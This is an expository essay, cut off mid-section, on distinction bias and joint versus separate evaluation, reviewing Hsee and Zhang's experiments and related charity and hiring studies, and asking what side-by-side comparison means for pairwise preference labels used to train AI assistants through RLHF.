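# Distinction Bias: Why Side-by-Side Comparison Can Mispredict Satisfaction, and What That Means for AI Preference Labels

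## Joint and separate evaluation, and how AI models learn from comparisons

Distinction bias is an error in predicting satisfaction. People who compare two options side by side tend to overestimate how much the differences will matter later, when they live with one option and no longer see the other. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang, of the University of Chicago's business school, named the bias in 2004 while writing about careers, purchases and happiness. A similar question arises for AI chat assistants, because developers train them partly on records of which of two answers someone preferred, while users mostly read one answer at a time.

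*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) opens with a person choosing between two job offers. One job is tedious and pays $70,000 a year; the other is interesting and pays $60,000. She wants the job that will make her happier, so she tries to predict how much the extra $10,000 and the more interesting work would each add to her happiness. Hsee and Zhang expect her to be about right about the work but to overestimate the effect of the money. The $10,000 difference looks large when she compares the two salaries, but once she starts work she will receive only one of them, and either is decent. Tedious work, however, feels bad even without an interesting job to compare it with. She may therefore take the higher-paying job and be less happy than she would have been in the other.

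All of this depends on both salaries falling on the same side of whatever figure she considers adequate. If she thinks $65,000 is the going rate, and one offer is above that and the other below it, the difference may well still matter to her after she has chosen.

She goes through two situations here, which psychologists call joint evaluation and separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options side by side. In separate evaluation, which Hsee and Zhang also call single evaluation, a person judges or experiences one option with no explicit alternative in view. Distinction bias occurs when a person in joint evaluation overpredicts how much the difference between two values will affect experience in separate evaluation.

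Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. A buyer who views houses one at a time falls in between, because she still remembers last week's house. Pure separate evaluation requires different people for each option, since a person who judges one option today and another tomorrow can compare the second with her memory of the first. Even someone who has seen only one option compares it with something, if only zero or a vague norm.

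### When a change of preference is a mistake

Economists mostly use "utility" to mean the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which they infer from people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility. They distinguish it from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels as it happens, and from predicted utility, which is how someone expects it to feel. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Their decision utility is therefore equal, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

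A satisfaction score given afterwards is only indirect evidence of what someone experienced. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the procedure as a whole. The later ratings followed the average of the discomfort at the worst moment and at the end, and had almost no relation to how long the procedure had lasted (a correlation of .03).

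In a hiring study that Hsee published in 1996, participants imagined that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could write in a special computer language, KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale. The other had written 10 programs and had a 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates would pay the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200 on average. But when each participant saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with high grades would pay $32,700 on average, while those who saw the experienced one would pay $26,800. Hsee and colleagues explain this reversal by how hard each fact is to judge alone. A student knows what a 4.9 means, but can't easily tell whether 70 programs is a lot without seeing that the other candidate wrote 10.

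The hiring study shows that people's ranking of the candidates depended on whether they saw one or two, which is an inconsistency. It doesn't show which group was wrong, because nobody made a forecast and no programmer went to work. Kahneman's 1994 essay *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption* distinguishes logical criteria of rationality, which one can check entirely within a person's preferences, from substantive criteria, which need an independent evaluation of how the decision turned out. The hiring reversal fails a logical test. To find a substantive failure, a study would need someone to predict or choose an experience and someone to then have it.

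In 2004, Hsee and Zhang added a check on accuracy by comparing the predictions of people who saw several options with the reports of people who faced only one. Because a prediction can be wrong, a mismatch between the two counts as a bias and not just a difference. If people also choose an option when another would have given them a better experience, this is called choice–experience inconsistency.

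Calling these choices errors still assumes that they should be judged by the experience they lead to. Kahneman and colleagues state that their analysis covers only cases where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility a relevant criterion. A person who takes the tedious job to pay off a parent's debts may have predicted exactly how she would feel.

### From two answers to a score

Developers usually train an assistant on comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already follow instructions and have it produce several responses to each prompt. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used a small academic version of the process, had the model Alpaca-7B produce five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. A judge, either a person or another AI model, then reads the prompt with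 two of the responses and records which is better, or that they are equal. This record is called a pairwise label.

Next the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. The last step, optimisation, uses these scores. In best-of-n sampling, the method Bansal and colleagues used, the assistant generates n responses and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In both cases, the reward model scores each response on its own, even though it learned about quality only from pairs.

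The bridge from pairs to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here P is the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses to the same prompt. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 0.73, and if A's score is higher by 3, it is about 0.95.

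*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, derives the formula above by first giving each item a positive "strength" p. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength, p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r(A)) gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

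The reward model is trained to assign scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Over many thousands of pairs, reducing this penalty raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

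The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so a label can place A above B without showing whether A is good. Lambert notes in the preference-data chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and that all of them may be incorrect. In Hsee and Zhang's account of separate evaluation, a person facing one option registers mainly whether it is good or bad, which the formula leaves undetermined.

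Outsiders can't easily establish how much current systems depend on pairwise labels. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on the subject, Lambert states that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, which developers reduce to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings of single answers as secondary data. He has bought human data for a team at Hugging Face, but his is one practitioner's account of an industry that discloses little. He notes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

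Developers can also collect other kinds of feedback. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option of a tie, though the reward model received only which answer was preferred, not how strongly. Many products let users give a single response a thumbs up or down. Algorithms can train on these reactions directly, but Lambert says developers do not often use these alternatives extensively. Where software can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can build pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. No judge compares the answers, so distinction bias cannot affect these labels. Any problems caused by comparison should therefore appear mainly where there is no right answer to check, as with tone or clarity.

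### Two answers for the labeller, one for the user

Suppose two answers to a question about a lease are both correct and easy to follow, but one lists a few more exceptions. Labellers who see them together may consistently pick the one with the longer list. If they do, the reward model will score that answer well above the other, and training will push the assistant towards longer lists. Yet a user who received only the shorter answer might have been just as satisfied. This is an inference from the theory, and there is little direct evidence that it happens.

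Hsee and Zhang discuss a similar problem among people who choose on behalf of others. Lawyers choosing for clients and policymakers choosing for constituents usually compare options that the people who live with the result never see. Hsee and Zhang argue that for this reason alone, even a well-meaning agent who shares the tastes of the people she serves may choose badly. A labeller is in the same position when she chooses between responses on behalf of users.

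The parallel is imperfect, however, because a labeller who records which answer is better has not necessarily predicted what a user will feel. By the standard that separates the hiring study from the 2004 experiments, a mismatch between her label and users' reactions is then only an inconsistency. It becomes an error when a developer who wants users to be satisfied treats the label as a forecast of their satisfaction. Users also don't always evaluate answers separately, since some remember an earlier answer or put the same question to a second assistant.

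There are three views of side-by-side comparison, and most of the evidence behind them concerns people choosing things other than AI answers. The first, from Hsee and Zhang, is that comparison misleads people by magnifying differences they hardly notice once the alternative is gone. The second is that comparison informs people, because they may not be able to tell how good an option is without another to compare it with, as happened with the 70 programs. The third is that the right mode depends on the purpose. Hsee and Zhang allow for this themselves, and advise a woman buying a dress for a party where guests will compare dresses to compare them in the shop too.

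## The case that comparing options misleads people about living with one

Hsee and Zhang's case against comparison starts with things that people generally want more of, such as salary, floor space or sales of a book. They propose that a curve showing how good each amount seems has one shape when people see several amounts together and a different shape when they see only one.

In joint evaluation, the curve is fairly steep throughout. Someone who compares a house of 3,000 square feet with one of 4,000 can easily tell which is bigger, and she rates the bigger one higher. In separate evaluation, she has only a rough idea of how good 3,000 square feet is. She knows it is good because it is well above what she would call cramped, but she would have said much the same about 4,000. Her curve in separate evaluation therefore rises sharply around the reference point, where bad turns into good, and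 is nearly flat everywhere else.

Let J(x) be how happy she expects an amount x to make her when she sees it beside other amounts, and S(x) how happy x makes her when it is the only amount in view. For two values x₁ and x₂, of which x₂ is the better, she overpredicts the difference when

$$J(x_2) - J(x_1) > S(x_2) - S(x_1)$$

According to Hsee and Zhang, people overpredict how much the difference between two values will affect their happiness when the curve for side-by-side evaluation is steeper between those values than the curve for evaluating one option alone. If both values lie on the same side of the reference point, the single-option curve is nearly flat there and the side-by-side curve is not, so people overpredict. Hsee and Zhang call this a quantitative difference, and one of their examples is winning $4,000 in a casino rather than $2,000. If the reference point lies between the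 values, as it does between winning $1,000 and losing $1,000, the difference is qualitative. The single-option curve rises sharply at the reference point, so they expect no overprediction. People may even underpredict a qualitative difference if the two values are close together compared with the other values shown.

None of this would lead to mistakes if people allowed for the change of mode. A buyer who knew about the stair could notice how much bigger the second house seemed and remind herself that she would soon stop noticing the difference. Hsee and Zhang assume that people don't do this unprompted, and instead expect the feelings they have while comparing to last after the comparison ends.

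"Quantitative" and "qualitative" describe differences, not attributes. A stock's return is a number, but the difference between a loss and a gain is qualitative. For an investor who treats the market's 11% return as the line between good and bad, even 2% and 20% differ qualitatively, although both are gains. This may make the theory too flexible. If people in a study failed to overpredict, a defender could suppose that a reference point lay between the values, and Hsee and Zhang allow an attribute to have several reference points. Their own experiments mostly avoid the problem, because anyone can guess in advance that the reference point is no sales at all or the line between pleasant and unpleasant.

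### Why the curve flattens

Hsee and colleagues drew the stair in 1999 and tested how it depends on what people know. They asked 294 students to act as admissions officers and rate one foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw only one score for the applicant on an unfamiliar exam, either 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400.

Some students knew nothing about how other people did on the exam. Their average ratings rose only slightly with the score, from 5.13 for 1,100 to 5.84 for 1,400, and the differences were not statistically significant. Other students learned that the average score was 1,250. They rated the two scores below it 4.56 and 4.71 and the two above it 6.40 and 6.84, so most of the increase came between the two middle scores. A final group learned that the worst score was 1,100 and the best was 1,400. Their ratings rose steeply with the score,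 from 3.04 to 3.98, 6.52 and 8.30.

Separate evaluation produces a stair-shaped curve only when people know roughly what counts as adequate and not much else. When they know less, the curve can be flat throughout. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Desvousges and others, who asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. When people know more, the curve approaches the one for joint evaluation, so comparing options causes little overprediction. The 2004 theory therefore also has to assume that people have an intermediate level of knowledge about most attributes.

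Judgements may also come closer to a stair the more people rely on feeling rather than calculation, an idea for which Hsee and Zhang cite work by Hsee and Rottenstreich.

### Book sales, word lists and grades

To test the theory, Hsee and Zhang first asked 249 students at an American university to imagine that they loved writing poems and were trying to sell a book of them on campus. One group read four possible outcomes, in which the book had sold no copies, 80, 160 or 240. They compared these outcomes and predicted how they would feel in each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each read about one outcome and answered on the same scale. The average ratings were:

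| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw all four outcomes | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Students who saw one outcome | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the outcomes expected selling 240 books to make them 5.20 points happier than selling 80. Among students who saw only one outcome, the difference was 0.72 points and not significant. But the students who compared underpredicted the difference in happiness between selling no books and selling 80. They expected 1.68 points, while the other group's ratings differed by 4.96.

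Students who saw all four outcomes rated selling 80 copies at 3.34 on the nine-point scale, which is on the unhappy side, while students who heard only about the 80 sales were quite pleased. Comparison seems to have made a good result disappointing, as well as widening the gaps between good results. Perhaps the larger figures became the standard for success. Students may also have spread out their ratings simply because they had to place four outcomes on one scale.

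Nobody in this study had sold a book, so it compares imagined feelings with other imagined feelings. The second experiment, with 360 students, included a real experience, though a minor one. One group compared four tasks and predicted how they would feel after each. The tasks were reading 10 or 25 negative words, such as "hatred" and "loss", and reading 10 or 25 positive words, such as "love" and "win". Four other groups each did one of the tasks, without hearing about the others, and then reported how they felt.

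| Words to read | 25 negative | 10 negative | 10 positive | 25 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted after comparing all four tasks | 3.33 | 4.00 | 6.03 | 6.73 |
| Reported after doing one task | 4.64 | 4.62 | 6.69 | 6.27 |

Students who compared the tasks accurately predicted the effect of changing negative words to positive ones. They expected 10 positive words to leave them 2.03 points happier than 10 negative ones, and the difference in reported happiness among students who did the reading was 2.07. They were wrong about the effect of list length. They expected 15 more negative words to make them 0.67 points less happy and 15 more positive words to make them 0.70 points happier, but neither change made a reliable difference to the students who did the reading. If anything, those who read the longer positive list were slightly less happy.

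These errors are much smaller than those in the book study and may be less reliable. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with 824 online participants and reproduced the book result but not the word-list result (*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*).

Hsee and Zhang also ran a version of the book study in which the outcome was a professor's grade for the book (A, B, C or D) instead of its sales. Students who saw one grade gave almost identical ratings to those who saw all four, because students know what a B means without seeing a C next to it. This suggests that the flat stretch in the sales study came from not knowing how good 80 or 160 sales are, rather than from a general reluctance to use the whole scale when rating one outcome.

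It also marks a limit on the theory. Hsee and Zhang think that attributes as easy to judge as a grade are the exception, but they offer no survey of attributes to support this. How easy an attribute is to judge also varies from person to person. In *Hedonomics*, Tu and Hsee (2018) say that most buyers find the screen size of a 4K television hard to judge alone, since all the screens are very big, but that people who work in an electronics shop might find it easy.

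People may need no standard for judging some things, because they feel them directly. Hsee and others interviewed people in 31 Chinese cities about the temperature of their homes in winter and the value of their jewellery, according to Chicago Booth. People with warmer homes were happier with the temperature, both within and between cities. People with more valuable jewellery were happier with it than others in the same city, but residents of Wuhan and Shanghai were similarly happy with jewellery of very different value. The theory of the two curves seems to fit jewellery much better than heating.

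### Choosing the worse experience

A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If a buyer overestimates how much she will enjoy the larger of two otherwise identical houses, she loses nothing by buying it. To find people choosing the worse experience, Hsee and Zhang needed a trade-off in which one option had a quantitative advantage and the other a qualitative one.

The house becomes such a case if the smaller one is within walking distance of work and the larger one is an hour's drive away. Suppose, for simplicity, that a buyer's overall judgement is the sum of her judgements of size and commute. She chooses the larger house if the extra size seems to matter more than the drive when she compares the two, but she will be less happy there if the drive matters more once she lives in it. Both can happen because the extra size matters less to her after the move, while the drive remains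 just as burdensome. However, she has to overestimate the value of the space by enough to change her choice. If she hates driving, she may overestimate it and still correctly choose the smaller house.

Hsee and Zhang tested this with chocolate and memories on 243 students at a university on the east coast of China. One option was to recall and write about a failure in one's life while eating a 15-gram Dove chocolate. The other was to recall and write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Students could not take the chocolate home. The memories differ in kind, one unpleasant and the other pleasant, while the chocolates differ only in size.

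Some students compared the two options, chose one for themselves and carried it out. Others compared them and chose for students they didn't know. In both groups, 65% chose writing about a failure and eating a large chocolate over writing about a success and eating a small one. Students in two other groups each received one option without learning that there was another, and afterwards rated how it had felt from −4 (extremely unhappy) to +4 (extremely happy). The average rating was 2.41 for the success with the small chocolate and −0.71 for the failure with the large one.

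The choosers also predicted how each task and each chocolate would feel taken alone, and the students who did the tasks rated the two parts separately. This makes it possible to see which part the choosers got wrong:

| | Failure | Success | 15 g chocolate | 5 g chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by students choosing for others | −0.58 | 2.13 | 2.67 | 0.47 |
| Reported by students who made no choice | −2.23 | 2.29 | 1.65 | 1.94 |
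| Predicted by students choosing for themselves | −0.96 | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.02 |
| Reported by those same students afterwards | −1.29 | 2.56 | 1.75 | 1.11 |

The students who chose for others expected the larger chocolate to add 2.20 points over the smaller one, but people who ate the chocolates without knowing about the other size rated the larger one no higher. Hsee and Zhang correctly emphasise that the students did not overpredict the effect of the tasks, but they underpredicted it by quite a lot, expecting a difference of 2.71 points where the reports differed by 4.52. Both errors favour the option with the larger chocolate.

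The people who chose for others are the most important group for the theory. In the book and word-list experiments, students who compared outcomes might reasonably have predicted how each would feel to someone who knew about the alternatives. This time, the instructions ruled out that interpretation by stating that the recipients "will not know the existence of the other option" and that the goal was to give them the greatest happiness. The choosers still overpredicted the effect of the chocolate. They are also the group in these experiments most similar to labellers of AI answers.

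The students who chose for themselves offer a less direct test, as Hsee and Zhang acknowledge, because they still knew about the option they had turned down. Those who chose the success averaged 2.61, and those who chose the failure averaged 0.09. But these students sorted themselves into the two groups, and someone who expects to enjoy writing about a success may be a more cheerful person, so we can't attribute the whole gap to a bad choice. The comparison between the students who made no choice doesn't have this problem.

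### Other explanations for the choices

Lack of experience does not seem to explain why the choosers' predictions differed from the other students' ratings. The choosers had not yet eaten the chocolate or relived the failure, whereas the others gave their ratings after doing both and might have learned from the experience or grown used to it. To check this, Hsee and Zhang asked the students who made no choice to predict their overall feelings just before they began. Those about to write about a failure predicted −0.65 on average, and those about to write about a success predicted 2.52. Both figures are very close to the later reports, although these students had no more experience of the tasks than the choosers had. In a similar check in the word-list study, some students predicted their feelings about a single task without doing it, and their answers also resembled the reports rather than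 the predictions from comparison.

This is strong evidence that inexperience was not the cause. People who had never done the task could forecast it well if they had only one option to think about. The self-choosers did this too. Just before starting, when they had already settled on an option, those with the failure task predicted 0.24 and those with the success task 2.44, so they had in effect corrected the forecast once the choice was over. (The self-selection problem applies to these two figures as well.)

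A different explanation is that the choosers knew which option would feel better and wanted something else. Hsee and Zhang take this seriously because Hsee's other research describes people doing that. In one study, most participants chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although most said they would enjoy the heart more. Hsee and his co-authors call this lay rationalism, the tendency to give extra weight to what seem like sensible reasons, such as quantity and price. In another study, participants could do a short task for 60 points or a long one for 100. They could exchange 60 points only for vanilla ice cream and 100 points only for pistachio. Most did the long task, although most preferred vanilla. In both studies, people correctly predicted which option they would enjoy more but chose the other, whereas distinction bias is an error in the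 prediction.

To tell these apart, Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 students which option would make other participants happier, without asking them to choose. Of these students, 66% named the failure with the larger chocolate, almost the same share as had chosen it. That suggests the people who chose for others believed their choice would make those others happier.

I would be too quick to conclude that distinction bias explains the whole choice, however. 

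Most choosers picked the failure with the large chocolate, even though their separate ratings of the tasks and chocolates add up to a higher total for the success with the small one. Among students who chose for others, the average predicted totals were 2.09 for the failure and 2.60 for the success. Among those who chose for themselves, they were 1.35 and 3.19. On these averages, the second group would have had to give the chocolates about 2.4 times as much weight as the tasks to prefer the failure. People may not combine their feelings by adding them, and an average can differ from how most people felt. But something like lay rationalism could have contributed, particularly among students choosing for themselves, since the extra 33 students made predictions only about other people.

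The results could also arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that most students slightly prefer the failure with the large chocolate, and a minority strongly prefer the success with the small one. Most would then choose the first option, even though the second would have the higher average rating. Hsee and Zhang reply that there is no reason to think the minority's preference was stronger, and that this explanation does not explain the errors about the chocolate.

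The size of the gap makes this explanation implausible. The scale runs from −4 to +4, so no student could be more than 8 points happier with one option than with the other. If 65% of students were at least as happy with the failure option, and the other 35% were all 8 points happier with the success option, the average gap would be at most 2.8 points. The actual gap, among students who made no choice, was 3.12 points. Sampling error could explain the extra 0.32 points, but a minority of students would still have to move from one end of the scale to the other because of a memory and a few grams of chocolate.

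Hsee and Zhang then found the same pattern with unpleasant noise. Each episode paired a steady noise with a still picture, either 72 decibels with an ugly adult or 78 decibels with a cute baby. The noises differed in degree and the pictures in kind. Participants who chose between the episodes saw and heard samples of both first, so they knew more about their options than the students in the chocolate study did. They preferred the quieter noise with the ugly adult, both for themselves and for others. Yet among people who went through one of the episodes, those who got the louder noise and the baby were happier, whether or not they had made the choice. The study was unpublished at the time, and Hsee and Zhang summarise it without giving the means.

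In both studies, the researchers picked options to fit the theory, pairing a small difference in degree with an obvious difference between pleasant and unpleasant. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can make the mistake, but it gives little idea of how often they make it when choosing jobs or houses, which differ in dozens of ways that nobody has arranged to conflict.

Hsee and Zhang nevertheless think the chocolate study may resemble the way people pursue money. Almost everyone prefers more money to less, yet people in the 1990s were about as happy as people in the 1970s, who had less. They suggest that people compare levels of wealth when deciding whether to work for more, but mostly stop comparing when they report how happy they are. Within one society, richer people are slightly happier, perhaps because neighbours sometimes compare cars. Hsee and Zhang offer this alongside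 other explanations, such as that people get used to what they have and come to want more. Because those explanations also fit the facts, the facts can't show that the change from joint to separate evaluation is responsible.

### Judging in the mode of use

Hsee and Zhang explain their remedy with a story about a man buying high-end loudspeakers. He had narrowed his choice to two models at the same price. One was attractive and suited his furniture, and the other was ugly. A salesperson encouraged him to compare them in a soundproof room, where he found that the ugly pair sounded slightly but distinctly better, so he bought them. At home, their appearance soon annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement.

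He had probably heard a real difference. The trouble was that at home he had nothing to hear it against, while he could see that the speakers were ugly without looking at another pair. Hsee and Zhang describe three ways in which the salesperson could have let him try them:

1. The two pairs stand side by side, and the buyer switches between them with a remote control. The salesperson asks him to compare them carefully and say which he enjoys more.
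2. The pairs still stand side by side, but the salesperson asks him to concentrate on one, think about how much he enjoys it and write down his overall impression. He then does the same with the other.
3. The pairs are in different rooms. He listens to the first, writes down his impression, goes away for a cup of tea, and then listens to the second in the other room.

In the first audition, the listener hears both pairs and judges them against each other, which is joint evaluation. In the second, he still has both pairs in front of him, but the instructions encourage him to judge each one alone. The third is closest to separate evaluation, though he may remember the first pair when he hears the second. Hsee and Zhang expect the first method to predict his enjoyment of the speakers at home least accurately and the third to predict it most accurately. They present this as a guess, and none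 of their 2004 experiments compares the three methods.

Hiding the alternative may not be enough, either. Hsee and Zhang point out that a home buyer who views a single house is likely to compare it with her current home and notice that the new house has higher ceilings and a bigger kitchen. To predict how she will feel after a year there, she would also have to stop making that comparison.

This advice contradicts the usual guidance on making decisions, which is to lay out the alternatives and compare them directly. Hsee and Zhang advise people to choose in the mode in which they will later consume, which doesn't rule out all comparison. Their rule covers choices whose purpose is a good experience. Tu and Hsee repeated it in 2018 and extended it to other mismatches between choosing and consuming. For instance, someone who shops for groceries right after dinner may buy too little for breakfast,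 because she is choosing while full but will be eating while hungry.

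## The case that comparison is the better guide, and the case that it depends on the purpose

Hsee and Zhang's advice to choose in the mode of use assumes that a person's reaction to an option on its own is the right thing to predict. If selling 80 books would please someone about as much as selling 240, the difference matters little to her happiness. People who favour comparison think she reacts this way because she doesn't know how good 80 sales are, and that she would learn this from seeing other figures. Their case is strongest where a difference has consequences whether or not anyone notices it.

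### Lives saved and money spent on administration

Donors often prefer charities with low overhead, meaning those that spend little on administration. Yet *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) reports that research has found no correlation between a charity's overhead and how much good it does per dollar. The researchers suspected that donors rely on overhead because it is easy to judge. A percentage has an obvious minimum and maximum, whereas few people know whether saving 2 lives per $1,000 is a lot.

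To test this, they described two imaginary charities to 94 Americans online. Some participants saw one charity and others saw both. Each said how much they would give, up to a total of $500 across the charities they saw.

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, per $1,000 donated | $600 | $50 |
| Lives saved, per $1,000 donated | 5 | 2 |
| Average gift from people who saw one charity | $156 | $254 |
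| Average gift from people who saw both | $310 | $102 |

The shared budget may have widened the gap among people who saw both charities, because giving more to one meant giving less to the other. But it can't easily explain why they favoured the charity that attracted less money when shown alone.

A second study, with 201 participants, included two charities that each had $50 in overhead, but one saved 5 lives and the other saved 2. People who saw only one of them gave an average of $284 to the charity that saved 5 lives and $316 to the one that saved 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw both gave an average of $358 to the charity that saved 5 lives and $60 to the one that saved 2.

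Saving 2 lives and saving 5 are both plainly good, so Hsee and Zhang's theory predicts this flat response. A donor who hears only about the less effective charity may feel just as pleased with her gift as if she had given to the more effective one. But for every $1,000 she gives, three people die whom the other charity would have saved. If she was donating to save lives, someone could predict her satisfaction perfectly and still give her bad advice.

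Caviola and colleagues call the underlying error evaluability bias, which they define as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate rather than by criteria that people find more relevant on reflection. They conclude from the reversal that people mainly value saving lives. That conclusion assumes that people express their values better when they compare, which is the point in dispute. A defender of Hsee and Zhang could reply that comparison magnified the difference between 2 lives and 5 just as it magnified the difference between two chocolates. The best answer relies on a fact outside the experiment, that the number of survivors doesn't depend on how a donor looks at it. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that the donations were hypothetical and that their studies don't show that people express their own values wrongly.

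Comparison didn't lead participants to judge by lives alone, either. Some people in the second study compared the charity that saved 2 lives with one that saved 5 but spent $300 or $900 on administration. Average gifts to the more effective charity fell from $358 when its overhead was $50 to $294 when it was $300 and $241 when it was $900. The number of lives saved per $1,000 already took the overhead into account, so a donor who cared only about lives had no reason to give less when overhead was higher. Participants may have valued low overhead for its own sake, or taken high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption.

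The pattern was weaker in a third study, about cutting carbon dioxide emissions. People who saw only one charity gave more if it had low overhead, but people who saw both did not significantly favour either. Those who saw both gave an average of $240 to the charity that cut emissions by 500 tons and $181 to the one that cut them by 200. Perhaps few people have strong feelings about a difference of 300 tons of carbon dioxide, even when they can see it.

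Caviola and colleagues also found that a second figure could change people's judgement of a single charity. Participants who read that it saved 2 lives would give $287 on average, while those who read that it saved 2 out of every 10 people at risk would give $224. The charity saved 2 lives in both cases, so adding a figure that makes a result easier to judge doesn't guarantee that people will judge it better.

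### Hiring one candidate or choosing between two

The charity studies leave some doubt about what participants were trying to achieve. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) removed most of that doubt in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* by paying people for choosing well.

At a Harvard laboratory, students acting as employees did two rounds of a task. Some added sets of five two-digit numbers, and others searched for words in a grid of letters. Another 554 participants acted as employers. Each was told a candidate's sex and first-round score, a few irrelevant details, and that the average score was 10. Employers could hire the candidate or take someone at random from the pool. Bohnet and colleagues then paid them $1 for every correct answer their employee had given in the second round.

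Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored either 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10, and could hire either of them or draw at random. First-round scores predicted second-round scores well, but a candidate's sex did not.

In the adding task, 65% of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 hired him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw both candidates together, 57% hired the woman, 3% hired the man and the rest drew at random. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers in separate evaluation hired the weaker performer, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation.

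The design accounts for part of that fall. Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, so even random choice would have reduced each candidate's chances from 50% to 33%. The weaker candidate also always appeared next to a stronger one, but 8% is still far below 33%.

Comparison clearly made employers pay more attention to scores, but the evidence that it made them pay less attention to sex is weaker. When Bohnet and colleagues ran a regression that allowed the effects of both scores and stereotypes to differ between the two modes, only the difference in the effect of scores remained statistically significant. In the word task, employers took account of scores even when they saw only one candidate.

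Employers all knew that the average was 10, so they could tell that a 9 was below average without seeing anyone else. The benefit of comparison therefore did not come from supplying a missing reference point. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparing may prompt more careful reasoning. They also point out that a second candidate provides evidence. Suppose an employer believes that men are better at adding. A woman's score of 10 is evidence against that belief, and so is a man's score of 9. Together, the two scores may persuade the employer to hire the woman when her score alone would not.

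A smaller experiment supports the idea that employers were mistaken about performance rather than averse to hiring women. This time, employers saw one candidate's second-round score, which determined the employers' pay, so they had nothing to forecast. In the adding task, 35% hired the man and 41% hired the woman.

Comparison does not correct every mistaken belief. *If you rise, I fall* (Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo, 2022) reports nine studies that asked members of advantaged groups about policies that would help a disadvantaged group and leave their own group's resources unchanged. One policy increased mortgage lending to Latino homebuyers without changing the total amount lent to white homebuyers. Participants tended to think that such policies would harm their own group. In the last study, the researchers presented a harmless policy alongside a harmful one to help people see the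 difference, but the misperception persisted. Comparison makes it easy to see that a 10 is better than a 9, but it may not help when a false belief about how a policy works distorts someone's view of both options.

### An error that a second answer exposes

People who favour comparison can apply the same reasoning to AI answers. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give before moving out. The assistant replies, clearly and confidently, that she must give 30 days, although her lease requires 60. She has no reason to doubt the answer and gives it a high rating. A labeller who sees the same answer next to one that says 60 days knows that they can't both be right, so she may check the lease and prefer the correct one.

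On this view, the tenant's satisfaction is mistaken, because it depends on her not knowing about the error. Someone who judges answers by experienced utility can agree, since the tenant will be unhappy when the landlord charges her for another month. Her rating reflects only how she felt when she read the answer, before she acted on it.

However, a second answer helps only if it differs on the point that matters and the labeller checks which answer is right. Two answers from the same model could contain the same mistake. If they differ and she doesn't check, she may pick the one that sounds more certain. This argument is a reason to think comparison could catch errors, but it isn't evidence of how often it does.

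Some evidence from a simpler task suggests caution. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had some online workers count the spelling mistakes in each paragraph and others pick which of two paragraphs had more. The counts put paragraphs in the wrong order 46% of the time, compared with 40% for direct comparisons and 50% expected from guessing. Workers who compared also spent much less time on the task, so they may have read less carefully. The paragraphs did not answer the same question, so workers had no contradictions to alert them to mistakes. Still, putting two texts side by side did not make the mistakes easy to find.

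### Why comparisons can be more reliable than scores

There is also a statistical case for comparisons that predates AI assistants. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of pairwise judgements in 1927, 25 years before Bradley and Terry published theirs. By the 2010s, researchers were asking whether to collect scores or comparisons from online workers and from students grading each other's homework.

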